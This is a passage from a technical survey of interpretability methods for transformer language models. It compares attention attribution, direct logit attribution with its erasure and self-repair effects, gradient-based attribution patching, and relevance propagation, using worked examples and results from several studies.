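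Franco and colleagues tested ACC++ on indirect object identification, a standard task in which the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to" with "Mary". In GPT-2 Small, the average circuit shrank from 205 nodes and 639 edges with ACC to 85 nodes and 154 edges with ACC++. In Gemma-2 2B, it shrank from 688 nodes and 7,086 edges to 87 nodes and 215 edges. Removing the selected signals lowers the attention weight by construction, so the circuits' small size alone doesn't show that they explain the model's answer. Deleting some of the signals in the running model gives better evidence, because it often had a measurable effect on the task while barely changing the residual stream.

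The circuits also show that a head can attend for different reasons on similar prompts, so identifying the head is not enough to explain why it attended. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the answer is the second name. Four heads of GPT-2 Small mark "Kelly" with a signal that an automated procedure describes as "second item in a parallel pair". Another head writes the matching signal at the final "to", and head 9 of layer 9 then attends to "Kelly" and not to "Jack". When the answer is the first name, head 9 of layer 9 relies on more general cues about sentence structure. In Pythia-160M, the circuits vary more with the wording of the prompt than with the order of the names.

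Such descriptions are less dependable in Gemma-2 2B, the newer model. In a statistical test comparing each signal's strongest contexts with random ones, 63% of the signals were interpretable in GPT-2 Small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. A language model wrote and judged the descriptions, which Franco and colleagues call suggestive.

ACC++ also doesn't trace what caused an MLP layer to write a signal, so tracing stops at every MLP, much as it does at an error node. Its edges describe the causes of attention, while those of an ordinary attribution graph describe the content that attention carries, so a prompt that depends on both may need both kinds of graph. Like QK attribution, ACC++ requires a frozen normalization scale to split a normalized residual stream into signals.

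*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* uses pieces of the query and key weight matrices as units. These pieces can receive attributions, so the trace continues backwards from a query. In one example, a query piece in layer 2 is active on the token "v". It receives much of its attribution from the attention output of layer 1, which seems to supply information about a closing angle bracket. On the "<" token, two of the active key pieces respond to opening brackets and other delimiters. This chain runs through two attention layers and ends at a query, which an ordinary attribution graph would omit.

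### Why this position and not another

Signals P and Q also show how the other methods handle competition between positions. A multi-token transcoder treats the weight of 0.88 as fixed and reports neither signal. A method that lists contributors to A's score, such as QK attribution, would rank P first. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* divides scores among subspaces and has the same problem when we apply it to one position at a time. Explaining the difference between A's and B's scores ranks Q first, because Q contributes 2 to the difference and P contributes 0. Only ACC++ does this without needing B to be specified as the competitor.

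In the sparse model, P matters more. Whether a gate opens depends only on that pair's own score. If we ignore the usual division by the square root of the head's width, A's gate opens with a probability of 0.88, or 0.62 without P. The causes of A's high score therefore fully explain why its gate opened, but not how much passes through it. The model applies the gates after the softmax and doesn't rescale the remaining weights, so a position with a closed gate still reduces the weights of the others. If B's score rose to 2 while its gate stayed closed, B would contribute nothing, but A's weight would drop from 0.88 to 0.50. A diagram that shows only the open gates would omit B, even though B caused the drop.

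The result of ACC++ depends on its threshold. Removing Q is enough if A's weight has to fall below 0.6, but no removal is enough if it has to fall below 0.4, because the head attends equally to both tokens once both signals are gone. Franco and colleagues choose the threshold with a heuristic based on the attention weight multiplied by the number of available positions, a product that equals 1 when attention is uniform. They leave a more principled rule to future work.

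## Detecting contributions that later layers cancel or replace

Suppose direct logit attribution (DLA) credits a head with 1.0 of a logit, but removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.3. Even if the normalization scale stays the same, both numbers can be correct, because a later component can make up the difference in two ways:

| | Head | Later component | Logit | Later component without the head | Logit without the head |
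|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | 1.0 | −0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Replacement | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

With erasure, the later component cancels most of what the head wrote, so the credit of 1.0 overstates the head's net contribution to the logit. With replacement, the head supplies the whole logit, and the later component contributes only when the head is missing. The DLA value and the total effect are the same in both rows, but the later component's contribution in the original run differs.

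### A head whose output later heads erase

A residual stream has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons and head outputs writing to it. Elhage and colleagues therefore speculated that some components clear out old information to make room. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case in GELU-4L, a four-layer model with eight heads per layer. They measured how much of a component's output $b$ is still present in a later vector $a$ with the projection ratio:

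$$\text{PR}(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|b\|^2}$$

If a head writes $(2, 0)$ and the residual stream is later $(0.3, 4)$, the ratio is 0.15.

On 300 samples of training text, the ratio for the output of head 2 in layer 0 stayed at about 1 until the end of layer 1. Its median fell to 0.12 after the attention heads of layer 2. Six of those eight heads wrote in the opposite direction to the early head's output and together removed about 91% of it.

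To test whether the opposite directions were a coincidence, the researchers subtracted the early head's output from the input that the six heads use to compute their values. The ratio after layer 2's attention then stayed at 0.91, so the six heads remove the early head's output because it is present in that input. The ratio still fell in later layers, which suggests that other components remove the output too.

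To see how this affects DLA, Janiak and colleagues applied it to the difference between the logits of the model's two most likely next tokens at every position of 30 texts. They compared the early head's DLA value with the DLA value of the part of the six heads' output that depends on the early head. The correlation was −0.70 and the slope was −0.61, so for every 1.0 that DLA attributed to the early head, the six heads removed about 0.61 on average.

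They then looked for tokens whose unembedding vectors line up with the early head's output, and wrote prompts that make the model predict them:

| Prompt | Prediction | Runner-up | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the" | bottom | top | 1.07 |
| "I went to university at Michigan" | State | University | 1.89 |
| A Python class whose next line starts with "def" | double underscore | get | 3.02 |
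| "The church I go to is the Seventh-day Adventist" | Church | church | 0.94 |

DLA gives the early head substantial credit on all four prompts. But when the researchers replaced the head's input with unrelated text, its DLA value barely changed. By this measure, the head raises "bottom" relative to "top" even in texts unrelated to cupboards. The same replacement greatly changed the DLA values of the other heads that had the highest values on these prompts.

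This last test shows that the head's score doesn't depend on the prompt. It doesn't show erasure by itself, because a constant contribution could still reach the output, so both experiments are needed as evidence of erasure. Subtracting the head's average output before computing DLA would probably have removed most of the misleading attribution, but it wouldn't have revealed the erasing heads. The study covers one head in one small model, with prompts designed to make DLA fail, so we can't infer from it how common the problem is.

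Some evidence suggests that milder cancellation is widespread. *Closed Gates Leak* (2026) studies gated MLPs, which most current language models use, and describes a term in each that shrinks every direction in the residual stream by 10% to 47% per layer. At 10% per layer, only 35% of a contribution would survive ten layers if nothing restored it. DLA would still count the full contribution, so we should be more suspicious of a high score in an early layer than in a late one.

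An attribution graph handles erasure by attention heads somewhat better, because each edge sums over all paths through OV circuits. The original contribution and its erasure cancel within one edge if they start from the same token, and appear as two edges of opposite sign if they start from different tokens. Erasure by an MLP appears as a separate feature with a negative edge. The usual influence scores take the absolute value of every edge, so a feature and the one that cancels it can both rank as important.

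### Compensation in the Chinchilla models

*Interpretability in the Wild* reported backup heads in GPT-2 Small, which contribute more when other heads are disabled. McGrath and colleagues later studied the same phenomenon in Chinchilla 7B, a Google DeepMind model with 32 layers, using 1,209 factual prompts. They compared each layer's DLA value with the effect of replacing its output with outputs from other prompts. In most layers, the replacement did less damage than the DLA value suggested, even though it also deprived later layers of information.

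In one example, replacing the output of attention layer 18 increased the contribution of attention layer 20, which the researchers called the Hydra effect. Some late MLP layers that had been lowering the logit of the predicted token also lowered it less. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The share from each response changed with depth, and when the researchers disabled layer 23, nearly all the response came from the MLPs. Much of what looks like replacement is therefore MLP layers erasing less because there is less to erase. The model showed these responses even though it was trained without dropout, the random disabling of parts of a network during training, which had been suggested as a cause of backup behaviour.

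McGrath and colleagues froze the RMSNorm scale when they measured direct effects but not when they disabled a layer, so changes in the scale could explain some of the gap between the two measures, even if no later layer changed its output.

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) made a similar comparison in the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model on multiple-choice questions. They selected 45 attention heads and MLP layers that supplied 80% of the positive direct contributions to the correct letter. To measure total effects, they replaced each component's output with its output on a question with a different answer. The total effects tracked the direct ones "only somewhat".

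The two components with the highest direct effects had much smaller total effects. Lieberum and colleagues had no satisfying explanation, but suggested that later layers might weaken logits that are too strong, and that the frozen scale might contribute. Head 18 of layer 24, by contrast, had a total effect far above its direct effect. Later heads use its output in their queries to find the correct letter, so it acts through their attention patterns. Replacing all 45 components at once transferred nearly all of the model's performance, so DLA was useful for selecting the group even though it poorly predicted the total effects of individual components.

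### How much the normalization scale contributes

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied single heads on ordinary text, whereas earlier work had studied whole layers and narrow tasks. They replaced a head's output with its output on unrelated text and defined self-repair as the part of the expected drop in the logit that doesn't occur. If a head has a DLA value of 0.5 and the logit falls by 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

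Researchers found self-repair in several model families, including Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama, mostly in later layers. The amount of repair varied widely between tokens, even for the same head. It could be negligible on one token and exceed the head's whole contribution on another, so that removing the head raised the logit.

The researchers had expected attention and MLP layers to do almost all of the repairing, but the final normalization also contributed. Let $s$ and $s'$ be the scales before and after the change. If nothing else responds,

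$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{s}{s'}-1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{s}{s'}\,\Delta\text{DLA}$$

This is the earlier formula for the normalization gap in another form. Suppose the logit is 10 and the removed head's DLA value is 0.5. If the scale falls by 2%, so that $s/s' \approx 1.02$, the logit changes by $0.2 - 0.51 = -0.31$ rather than the expected $-0.5$. This small change in scale offsets 38% of the expected loss because it amplifies the entire remaining logit.

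Removing a head usually shrinks the normalization scale, because the outputs of heads that favour the correct token tend to point along the residual stream. For one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, replacing its output with its output on other text shrank the scale on 91% of the tokens where the head mattered most, and replacing it with zeros shrank the scale on 100% of them.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization makes up for about 30% of a head's direct contribution. This figure is rough because it covers only the 2% of tokens on which each head contributed most. They also clipped every token's percentage to between 0 and 100, since the raw values were too extreme to average. They note that the figure could partly reflect normalization outweighing the head's contribution in 30% of cases. Elsewhere the paper describes the 30% as a share of the self-repair, which is a different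 quantity.

They also found individual neurons that contribute to the weakened erasure. In Llama-7B, a single neuron made up for at least 10% of one head's contribution in over 40% of cases. The neurons involved vary from prompt to prompt. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten that compensated most on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

### Is the response already present in the original run?

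Although Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair has a single explanation, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that it does. Their evidence comes from four instruction-tuned models, from the Llama 3, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families, that judged whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the total effect on the verdict.

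Instead of deleting these neurons, the researchers moved their activations in steps from the value on one statement towards the value on a matching statement with the opposite answer. At each step they measured the effect $E$ of later neurons and other small units on the verdict. Within the normal range of activations, it followed a straight line:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

Here $\lambda$ is 1 in the original run, 0 at the midpoint, where the signal for true or false is gone, and −1 when the signal is fully reversed. Of the 81 later units tested, 68 had a slope $\gamma$ reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of those 68, which means that they contribute more as the earlier signal weakens. Their response grows in proportion to the loss, which is evidence against a backup that switches on at some threshold.

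Ahmad and colleagues conclude that deletion only releases opposition that already existed. But their line fits both rows of the opening table. If we treat $\lambda = 0$ as removal, erasure has an own value of 0 and a slope of −0.7, while replacement has an own value of 0.7 and the same slope. The slope measures how strongly a unit responds, but we also need the unit's effect at $\lambda = 1$ to tell erasure from replacement. The study also covers only one main task, and its units were chosen because their output directions relate to words for truth or falsity.

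In this study, renormalization explained at most 4.5% of the response. This is compatible with the 30% that Rushing and Nanda found, because removing a head often shortens the residual stream, while moving a neuron towards its value on a matching statement doesn't necessarily do so.

### An exact account of the missing loss

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, divide the gap between DLA and total effect into parts that sum exactly. They use prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and measure the logit of "Mary" minus that of "John". They disable the heads that retrieve the right name and compute every other component's DLA before and after, always with the original scale:

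$$\text{drop in output} = D - R - B - N$$

$D$ is the direct contribution that the disabled heads lose. $R$ is the change in the contribution of copy-suppression heads, which lower the logit of a name that the model is about to predict. $B$ is the change in all other heads and MLP layers, and $N$ is the remainder, due to the final normalization. When ten heads in GPT-2 XL were disabled, the model made up for 0.97 logits of the loss. Weaker suppression accounted for 0.32 of this ($R$) and other components for 0.51 ($B$), which leaves about 0.14 for normalization ($N$).

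They also compared six Pythia models after removing similar amounts of direct contribution. In a further run, they held the copy-suppression heads and the main backup heads at their original outputs. These are the results for four of the models, in logits:

| Model | Direct contribution removed | Drop in output | Drop with both groups of heads held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.73 |
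| Pythia-1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | 0.82 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 1.02 |

Removing the heads slightly improved the two small models, while about two thirds of the damage remained in the two large ones. Preventing the other heads from responding brought the drop close to the DLA value in the small models and above it in the large ones. DLA therefore predicts the damage from removal much better in the large models, at least on this task. But Chinchilla 7B compensated for about 70% of the damage in its middle layers on factual prompts, so size alone doesn't determine how much a model compensates.

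A backup head can also matter more than the change in its DLA value suggests. In Pythia-12B, the net contribution of the other attention heads rose by only 0.07 logits after the damage, but holding the main backup heads at their original outputs increased the drop by 0.30, partly because later components use these heads' outputs.

Copy suppression also depends on attention patterns. Gupta and colleagues cite earlier evidence that the name the suppression heads attend to depends on the retrieval heads' output. An attribution graph with frozen patterns leaves out this dependence.

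### Evidence from models released in 2025

Most of these tests used models released in 2024 or earlier. An exception is the study of retrieval heads by Gema and colleagues, which includes Qwen3 and Gemma 3. Their score, like DLA, measures only direct contributions, so it has the same blind spots. They rank three sources of error from least to most serious for early heads:

1. The score omits the final normalization scale, as noted earlier.
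2. Later attention heads can amplify or cancel what a head wrote. Cancellation can even reverse the sign. If a head adds 1.0 and a later head responds by subtracting 1.3, the score is 1.0 but the net contribution is −0.3.
3. Later MLP layers can turn an output that has nothing to do with the answer token into one that promotes it. The head then gets a score near zero despite being useful.

Gema and colleagues point out that a tuned lens could in principle correct the first two errors. A tuned lens is a linear map, trained separately for each layer, that predicts the model's final logits from that layer's residual stream. But a linear map can represent the later heads' response only if their attention patterns stay fixed. And because the lens is trained on a whole corpus, it captures typical cancellation better than the cancellation on a particular prompt. When the researchers applied a tuned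 lens to Gemma-3-27B, most high-scoring heads were still in the late layers, but two heads in layer 11 joined the top ones.

The comparison with a causal test gave a result similar to the one in GELU-4L. In Gemma-3-12B, several heads in layer 0 had high scores, but inserting their outputs into a run without the relevant passage did little to help the model answer. Gema and colleagues suggest that later layers may cancel what these heads write, or that other heads may do the same job, so that no single head seems to matter. They couldn't tell which explanation was right. Cancellation seems more likely to us, because redundancy mainly hides a head's effect when we remove the head. In a run without the passage, the redundant heads have no answer to supply, so inserting the output of one useful head should still help.

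### A checking routine

For a component with a high DLA value, we suggest the following steps:

1. **Look for opposite scores.** Compute DLA for all components, including the negative ones, on a logit difference and over many prompts with different answers. A later component whose score falls whenever the first one's rises is a suspect. This is only a hint, because a third component could be driving both.
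2. **Follow the output through the layers.** Compute the projection ratio from the stored residual stream. A sharp fall shows where erasure may happen. A stable ratio isn't proof of the opposite, since another component may have written in the same direction.
3. **Test what the later component reads.** Subtract the first component's output only from the later component's input and see whether the negative score disappears. For an attention head, do this separately for the values and for the queries and keys. Changing only the values would miss copy suppression, in which the attention pattern responds.
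4. **Compare direct and total effects.** Replace the component's output with its output on other prompts and let everything respond. Recompute all DLA values with the original scale, so that the remainder shows the effect of normalization.
5. **Identify the kind of response.** If a later component was negative in the original run and moves towards zero, it was erasing. If it was near zero or positive and rises, it is replacing. A component that goes from −0.3 to 0.4 does some of each.
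6. **Test groups.** If removing one component does little, remove it together with the suspected backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* automates the search by testing which components become important once a given set is gone.

The first two steps need no runs beyond those that DLA already requires. The fourth takes much more compute if we apply it to every head. Gema and colleagues estimate that their causal test takes roughly a hundred times as much compute as their score, so it makes sense to use DLA to choose which heads to test.

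### Can DLA be blamed for this?

A defender of DLA can answer that it measures direct contributions, not importance. If a later layer cancels a positive contribution, that layer gets a negative score, and the scores still sum to the logit. On this view, the mistake is to look only at the largest positive scores.

We think this defence succeeds for replacement. The head did supply the logit in the original run, and its small total effect shows only that the model could have produced nearly the same logit without it. Judging the head by removal alone would lead to the wrong conclusion that it had done nothing.

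The defence is weaker for erasure. A score of 1.0 is still a correct term in the sum, but "this head promotes the answer" suggests an effect on the outcome, and most of the contribution never has one. The head may still matter, since other layers can read its output before it is erased, but DLA doesn't measure that either. Researchers do use DLA to decide which heads are important, and this often works for groups of heads. For a single head, it would be clearer to report both numbers and how they are related. With erasure, the head writes 1.0 towards the answer and a later component removes 0.7 of it. With replacement, the head supplies 1.0, and a later component would have supplied 0.7 without it.

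## Choosing between freezing a nonlinearity and differentiating through it

Measuring each component's total effect takes a separate run of the model, and large models have far too many components to test them all this way. *AtP\** (Kramár et al., 2024) counts 2.7 billion neuron activations in the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. A gradient estimates all of these effects with a single backward pass. It can pass through the softmax and normalization, so it can detect influences that a frozen attribution sets to zero. But a gradient describes only the effects of tiny changes, so its estimate can be inaccurate when removing a component is a large change, as it often is.

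### Where the gradients vanish

The derivative of an attention weight with respect to an attention score is

$$\frac{\partial A_j}{\partial s_k} = A_j\,(\delta_{jk} - A_k)$$

where $\delta_{jk}$ is 1 if $j = k$ and 0 otherwise. For a position's own score this is $A(1-A)$, which is 0.25 when the weight is one half and almost zero when the weight is close to 0 or 1. In the second case the head is saturated.

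The earlier head copies 3 from token A and −1 from token B, so its output is $4A - 1$, where $A$ is the weight on token A. Token B has a score of 0, and a single feature supplies all of token A's score. If we remove this feature's influence on the score, the weights become equal.

| Score of token A | Weight on token A | True drop in output | Gradient estimate | Frozen attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
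| 2 | 0.88 | 1.52 | 0.84 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 1.93 | 0.28 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 2.00 | 0.01 | 0 |

The more strongly the head attends to token A, the smaller the gradient-based attribution to the feature responsible. The gradient can also overestimate an effect. If both scores start at 0 and a change raises token A's score to 8, the gradient predicts that the output will rise by 8, which is four times the true rise.

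The derivative of normalization has a different blind spot. If the scale is the length of the residual stream $x$,

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x}\,\frac{x}{\|x\|} = \frac{1}{\|x\|}\left(I - \frac{x\,x^T}{\|x\|^2}\right)$$

The matrix in brackets deletes the part of a change that runs parallel to $x$. This is right for a change that only lengthens or shortens $x$, because normalization undoes such a change, but it can be badly wrong for larger changes. In the following table, the residual stream starts at $(3, 4)$, and the output is its first entry divided by its length, so the output starts at 0.6.

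| New residual stream | True change | Gradient estimate | Estimate with a frozen scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3.6) | 0.040 | 0.038 | 0 |
| (1.5, 2) | 0 | 0 | −0.3 |
| (−4, 3) | −1.4 | −0.8 | −1.4 |
| (−3, −4) | −1.2 | 0 | −1.2 |

The gradient gives a good estimate in the first two rows. In the last row, the change is parallel to the residual stream, so the gradient estimate is zero, but the change reverses the vector and the output falls by 1.2. Freezing the scale is exact in the last two rows because the vector's length stays at 5.

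Kramár and colleagues analyze a toy model that only normalizes its input. Freezing the scale gives a smaller error than differentiating through it if the new vector is as long as the old one, or if the angle between them exceeds 60 degrees and the new vector is at most twice as long. For small changes, freezing usually gives the larger error. This suggests freezing the scale when we replace an entire residual stream and differentiating through it when we change one head or neuron, but Kramár and colleagues left testing this to others.

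### Attribution patching

Activation patching replaces a component's output with its output on another prompt, reruns the rest of the model and records the change in some measure $L$, such as a logit difference. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed, estimates the result from a gradient:

$$\hat{I}(n) = \big(n_{\text{other}} - n_{\text{original}}\big)^T\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial n}$$

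Here $n$ is the component's output, and the gradient comes from the original run. Two forward passes and one backward pass give estimates for every component.

Kramár and colleagues looked for important components that this method ranks too low. They focused on these because patching the top-ranked components one at a time easily removes false positives but doesn't find the components that were missed. They found two causes of these misses and corrected both in a method called AtP\*.

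Saturated attention is the first cause. For a changed query, AtP\* computes the new scores, applies the softmax, and uses a gradient only for what comes after:

$$\hat{I}(\text{query}) = \sum_k \big(A'_k - A_k\big)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial A_k}$$

where $A'$ is the attention pattern with the new query. For a key, the method adds up the same expression over all the queries that can read it. In the last row of the softmax table, the weights change from nearly 1 and 0 to 0.5 each, and the gradients with respect to them are 3 and −1. The estimate is therefore a drop of 2.00, which is correct. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes.

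The second cause is cancellation. Suppose a neuron raises the output by 1.0 directly and lowers it by 0.9 through a later layer, for a total effect of 0.1. If the gradient overestimates the size of the second effect by 10%, the estimated total falls to 0.01 and the neuron drops far down the ranking. AtP\* repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocks the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the estimates. In the pass that blocks the layer responsible for the cancellation, the neuron's estimate rises to 1.0. The average helps find such neurons, but it doesn't estimate the size of the total effect.

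The tests used Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. On a factual prompt in the largest model, recomputing the softmax accounted for most of the improvement for the parts of attention heads. Many of the components this recovered were queries and keys whose replacement changed the attention pattern a lot. Blocking layers recovered three important neurons. Two had direct effects about 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects, as expected under the cancellation explanation, but the third had no direct effect.

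Cancellation varies from prompt to prompt, so blocking layers helps less when researchers average over many prompts. For such averages, Kramár and colleagues recommend recomputing the softmax for attention heads and using plain attribution patching for neurons. They judged the methods by how quickly each one led to the most important components, so their results don't measure how accurately the methods estimate effect sizes. They also propose checking for missed components by patching random subsets of the lower-ranked ones to put an upper limit on the effect of any one of them.

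### A test without LayerNorm

Nanda had called LayerNorm "a particularly thorny nonlinearity" for attribution patching, so removing it should have made the estimates more accurate. Baroni and colleagues tested this on their GPT-2 Small without LayerNorm, for which direct logit attribution is exact. On 480 indirect object identification prompts, they patched the residual stream before each layer, where attribution patching is known to do particularly badly.

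For each layer, they summed the absolute errors over all positions and compared the total with that of the control model, which kept LayerNorm. The average improvement was −0.026, with a standard deviation of 0.082 across layers, so the estimates were no better without LayerNorm and if anything very slightly worse.

Baroni and colleagues conclude that the errors probably come from the model's other nonlinearities, which seems right for GPT-2 Small on this task. DLA passes through only the final normalization, while a gradient from an early layer also passes through many softmaxes and activation functions, and an error in any of them spoils the estimate.

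### Relevance propagation with constant attention

Researchers who explain predictions by scoring the input tokens also reached this choice. Layer-wise relevance propagation redistributes the model's output backward, layer by layer, while keeping the total the same, a property called conservation. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) asked in *XAI for Transformers* whether a common, simpler method, which multiplies each input by its gradient, also conserves the total in a transformer.

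It doesn't. For LayerNorm, the total relevance of the inputs is the total relevance of the outputs multiplied by

$$1 - \frac{\text{Var}(x)}{\epsilon + \text{Var}(x)}$$

With a variance of 1 and an $\epsilon$ of one millionth, only about a millionth of the total remains. This is because multiplying the input by its gradient treats the whole input as the change, and the derivative of normalization removes nearly all of any change parallel to the input.

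Attention has the opposite problem when scores and content are correlated. In the head with scores of 2 and 0, the method attributes 2.52 to the copied content and 0.84 each to the query and the keys. These add up to 4.20, but the head's output is only 2.52.

Ali and colleagues therefore treat both the attention weights and the normalization scales as constants. A head's relevance then goes entirely to the content it copies, in proportion to what each position supplied:

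$$R(x_j) = \sum_i \frac{A_{ij}\,x_j}{\sum_k A_{ik}\,x_k}\,R(y_i)$$

Here $x_j$ is one entry of the content at position $j$, and $y_i$ is the same entry of the head's output at position $i$. In the example, token A gets 2.64 and token B gets −0.12, as in a frozen attribution, and the query gets nothing. In code, the method needs only a stop-gradient on the attention weights and the normalization scales, the same one that attribution graphs use.

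### Giving the attention weights a share

Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, agree about the normalization scale and derive the same rule for it from a Taylor expansion around zero. They object to constant attention weights because these leave out the part of the model that decides where to attend. Their method splits the relevance of each product of weight and value equally between the two factors, and then passes the weights' half through the softmax:

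$$R(A_{ij}) = \sum_p \frac{A_{ij}V_{jp}}{2\,O_{ip}}\,R(O_{ip}), \qquad R(s_{ij}) = s_{ij}\Big(R(A_{ij}) - A_{ij}\sum_k R(A_{ik})\Big)$$

$V$ is the values, $O$ is the head's output, and $p$ is an entry of these vectors. Each score's relevance is also split equally between query and key.

In the head with scores of 2 and 0, the content and the weights each get 1.26. The softmax rule passes 0.42 of the weights' share to token A's score and the remaining 0.84 to a bias term that belongs to no input. Achtibat and colleagues justify this term by noting that a softmax gives every position some weight even when all the scores are zero. Saturation remains a problem because the rule contains the derivative of the softmax. If token A's score is 8, that score gets only 0.005.

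In their tests, AttnLRP did better than constant attention:

| Model and task | Measure | Constant attention | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2-7B, film reviews | Faithfulness | 1.72 | 2.50 |
| LLaMA 2-7B, next word on Wikipedia | Faithfulness | 7.85 | 10.93 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, answering questions | Accuracy of top token | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| Flan-T5-XL, answering questions | Accuracy of top token | 0.91 | 0.94 |

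The faithfulness score is higher if the model's output falls quickly when the researchers replace the most relevant tokens first, and slowly when they replace the least relevant first. Accuracy is the share of questions for which the highest-scoring token lies within the correct answer in the text.

These numbers don't isolate the treatment of attention, so some of AttnLRP's advantage may come from other parts of the model. Achtibat and colleagues link the large gap on Mixtral to its gated MLPs and to the softmax that assigns tokens to different MLPs. The gap is small on Flan-T5-XL, which they describe as using only standard attention layers. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) reports that early implementations of Ali and colleagues' method applied relevance rules only inside attention blocks and not to MLP activation functions.

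Both methods also share a gap in how they handle position. According to *Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025), earlier relevance rules for transformers ignore the positional encoding entirely, which breaks conservation and loses the relevance due to a token's position.

### One function, two attributions

The equal split has a stranger consequence, which You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, demonstrate with the product $2 \times 3 \times 4 = 24$. The result doesn't depend on which multiplication comes first, but the relevance does:

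| Order of multiplication | Relevance of 2 | Relevance of 3 | Relevance of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2 × 3) × 4 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| 2 × (3 × 4) | 12 | 6 | 6 |

Removing any one of the factors changes the product by 24. AttnLRP lacks implementation invariance, which means its results can depend on how a program computes a function as well as on the function itself.

To see how much this matters in a trained network, You and colleagues built two small image classifiers with attention but no softmax. The networks had the same weights and computed the same function, but multiplied the query, key and value matrices in different orders. The two sets of AttnLRP scores had a correlation of only 0.79, and their correlations with the effect of deleting single pixels were 0.07 and −0.07. Integrated Gradients, which ACC++ uses for its rankings, gave identical scores for both networks. Those scores had a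 correlation of −0.37 with the effects of deletion, so invariance alone doesn't make an attribution accurate.

A standard transformer has a softmax between the two products, which prevents this reordering. You et al. therefore ran a separate test on BERT, an older language model that reads text in both directions. They compared each method's scores with the effect of masking one token at a time. On short film reviews, the average correlation was 0.52 with constant attention and 0.22 with AttnLRP. On longer reviews, the correlations were nearly equal, at 0.26 and 0.25.

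On the short reviews, propagating through the attention pattern did not predict the effect of masking a token better than holding the pattern constant, even though masking can change the pattern. This suggests that a poor linear estimate of the softmax can hurt predictions more than leaving the softmax out. Holding attention constant helped most in the middle and late layers, and AttnLRP's rules could be more useful in early ones.

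The choice of test also matters. In a test that removed tokens cumulatively in order of relevance, AttnLRP did slightly better on the short reviews (0.83 against 0.79), and constant attention did better on the long ones.

### Relevance patching

Relevance patching (RelP) keeps the formula of attribution patching but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from relevance propagation. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) froze the normalization scales and changed how the backward pass treats MLP activation functions. They didn't freeze the attention patterns, so ordinary gradients still passed through the softmax.

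For an activation function, RelP uses the ratio of output to input in place of the slope. Which is more accurate depends on the change in input. For example, SiLU, a common activation function, has an output of 1.76 at an input of 2, so the ratio is 0.88, while the slope is 1.09. If a patch lowers the input to 0, the output falls by 1.76. The ratio predicts this exactly, while the slope predicts a fall of 2.18. If the patch instead raises the input to 4, the output rises by 2.17. The slope predicts 2.18, while the ratio predicts only 1.76. In gated MLPs, which multiply two numbers that both depend on the input, RelP also halves the gradient of the product.

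Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared plain gradients and RelP with activation patching on 100 prompt pairs for indirect object identification. The table shows the correlations for five of their eight models, rounded to two decimals, with plain gradients first and RelP second.

| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.75 / 0.97 | 0.98 / 0.96 | 0.20 / 0.99 |
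| GPT-2 Large | 0.74 / 0.85 | 0.46 / 0.97 | 0.01 / 0.96 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.70 / 0.87 | 0.88 / 0.90 | 0.50 / 0.95 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 / 0.77 | 0.94 / 0.96 | 0.91 / 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 / 0.55 | 0.40 / 0.57 | 0.47 / 0.62 |

Plain gradients beat RelP in only one of the 24 comparisons, on the attention outputs of GPT-2 Small. RelP improved the results most for the residual stream and MLP outputs. For attention outputs, plain gradients were already good in most models.

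The RelP study and Baroni and colleagues both patched the residual stream of GPT-2 Small, but only the RelP study found an improvement. RelP changed the treatment of activation functions as well as the normalization. The simplest explanation is that the activation functions caused most of the error, though a converted model may also differ from the original in other ways. Running RelP with one rule at a time would settle the question.

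In a second experiment, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used RelP to find the dictionary features that make verbs agree with their subjects in Pythia-70M. The circuits reproduced the model's behaviour about as well as those found with Integrated Gradients, which needed ten steps, while RelP needed one backward pass.

### How much credit should go to queries and keys?

*Layer-wise Target Propagation* lets the user adjust how credit is split between content and attention. The method starts from the answer token's output direction and carries it backward through the model with frozen normalization scales. At each head, it divides the credit among the query, key and value paths using fixed weights, which default to 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. It handles the softmax much as AttnLRP does. In a gated MLP, it assigns half of the credit to the gate and half to the number the gate multiplies.

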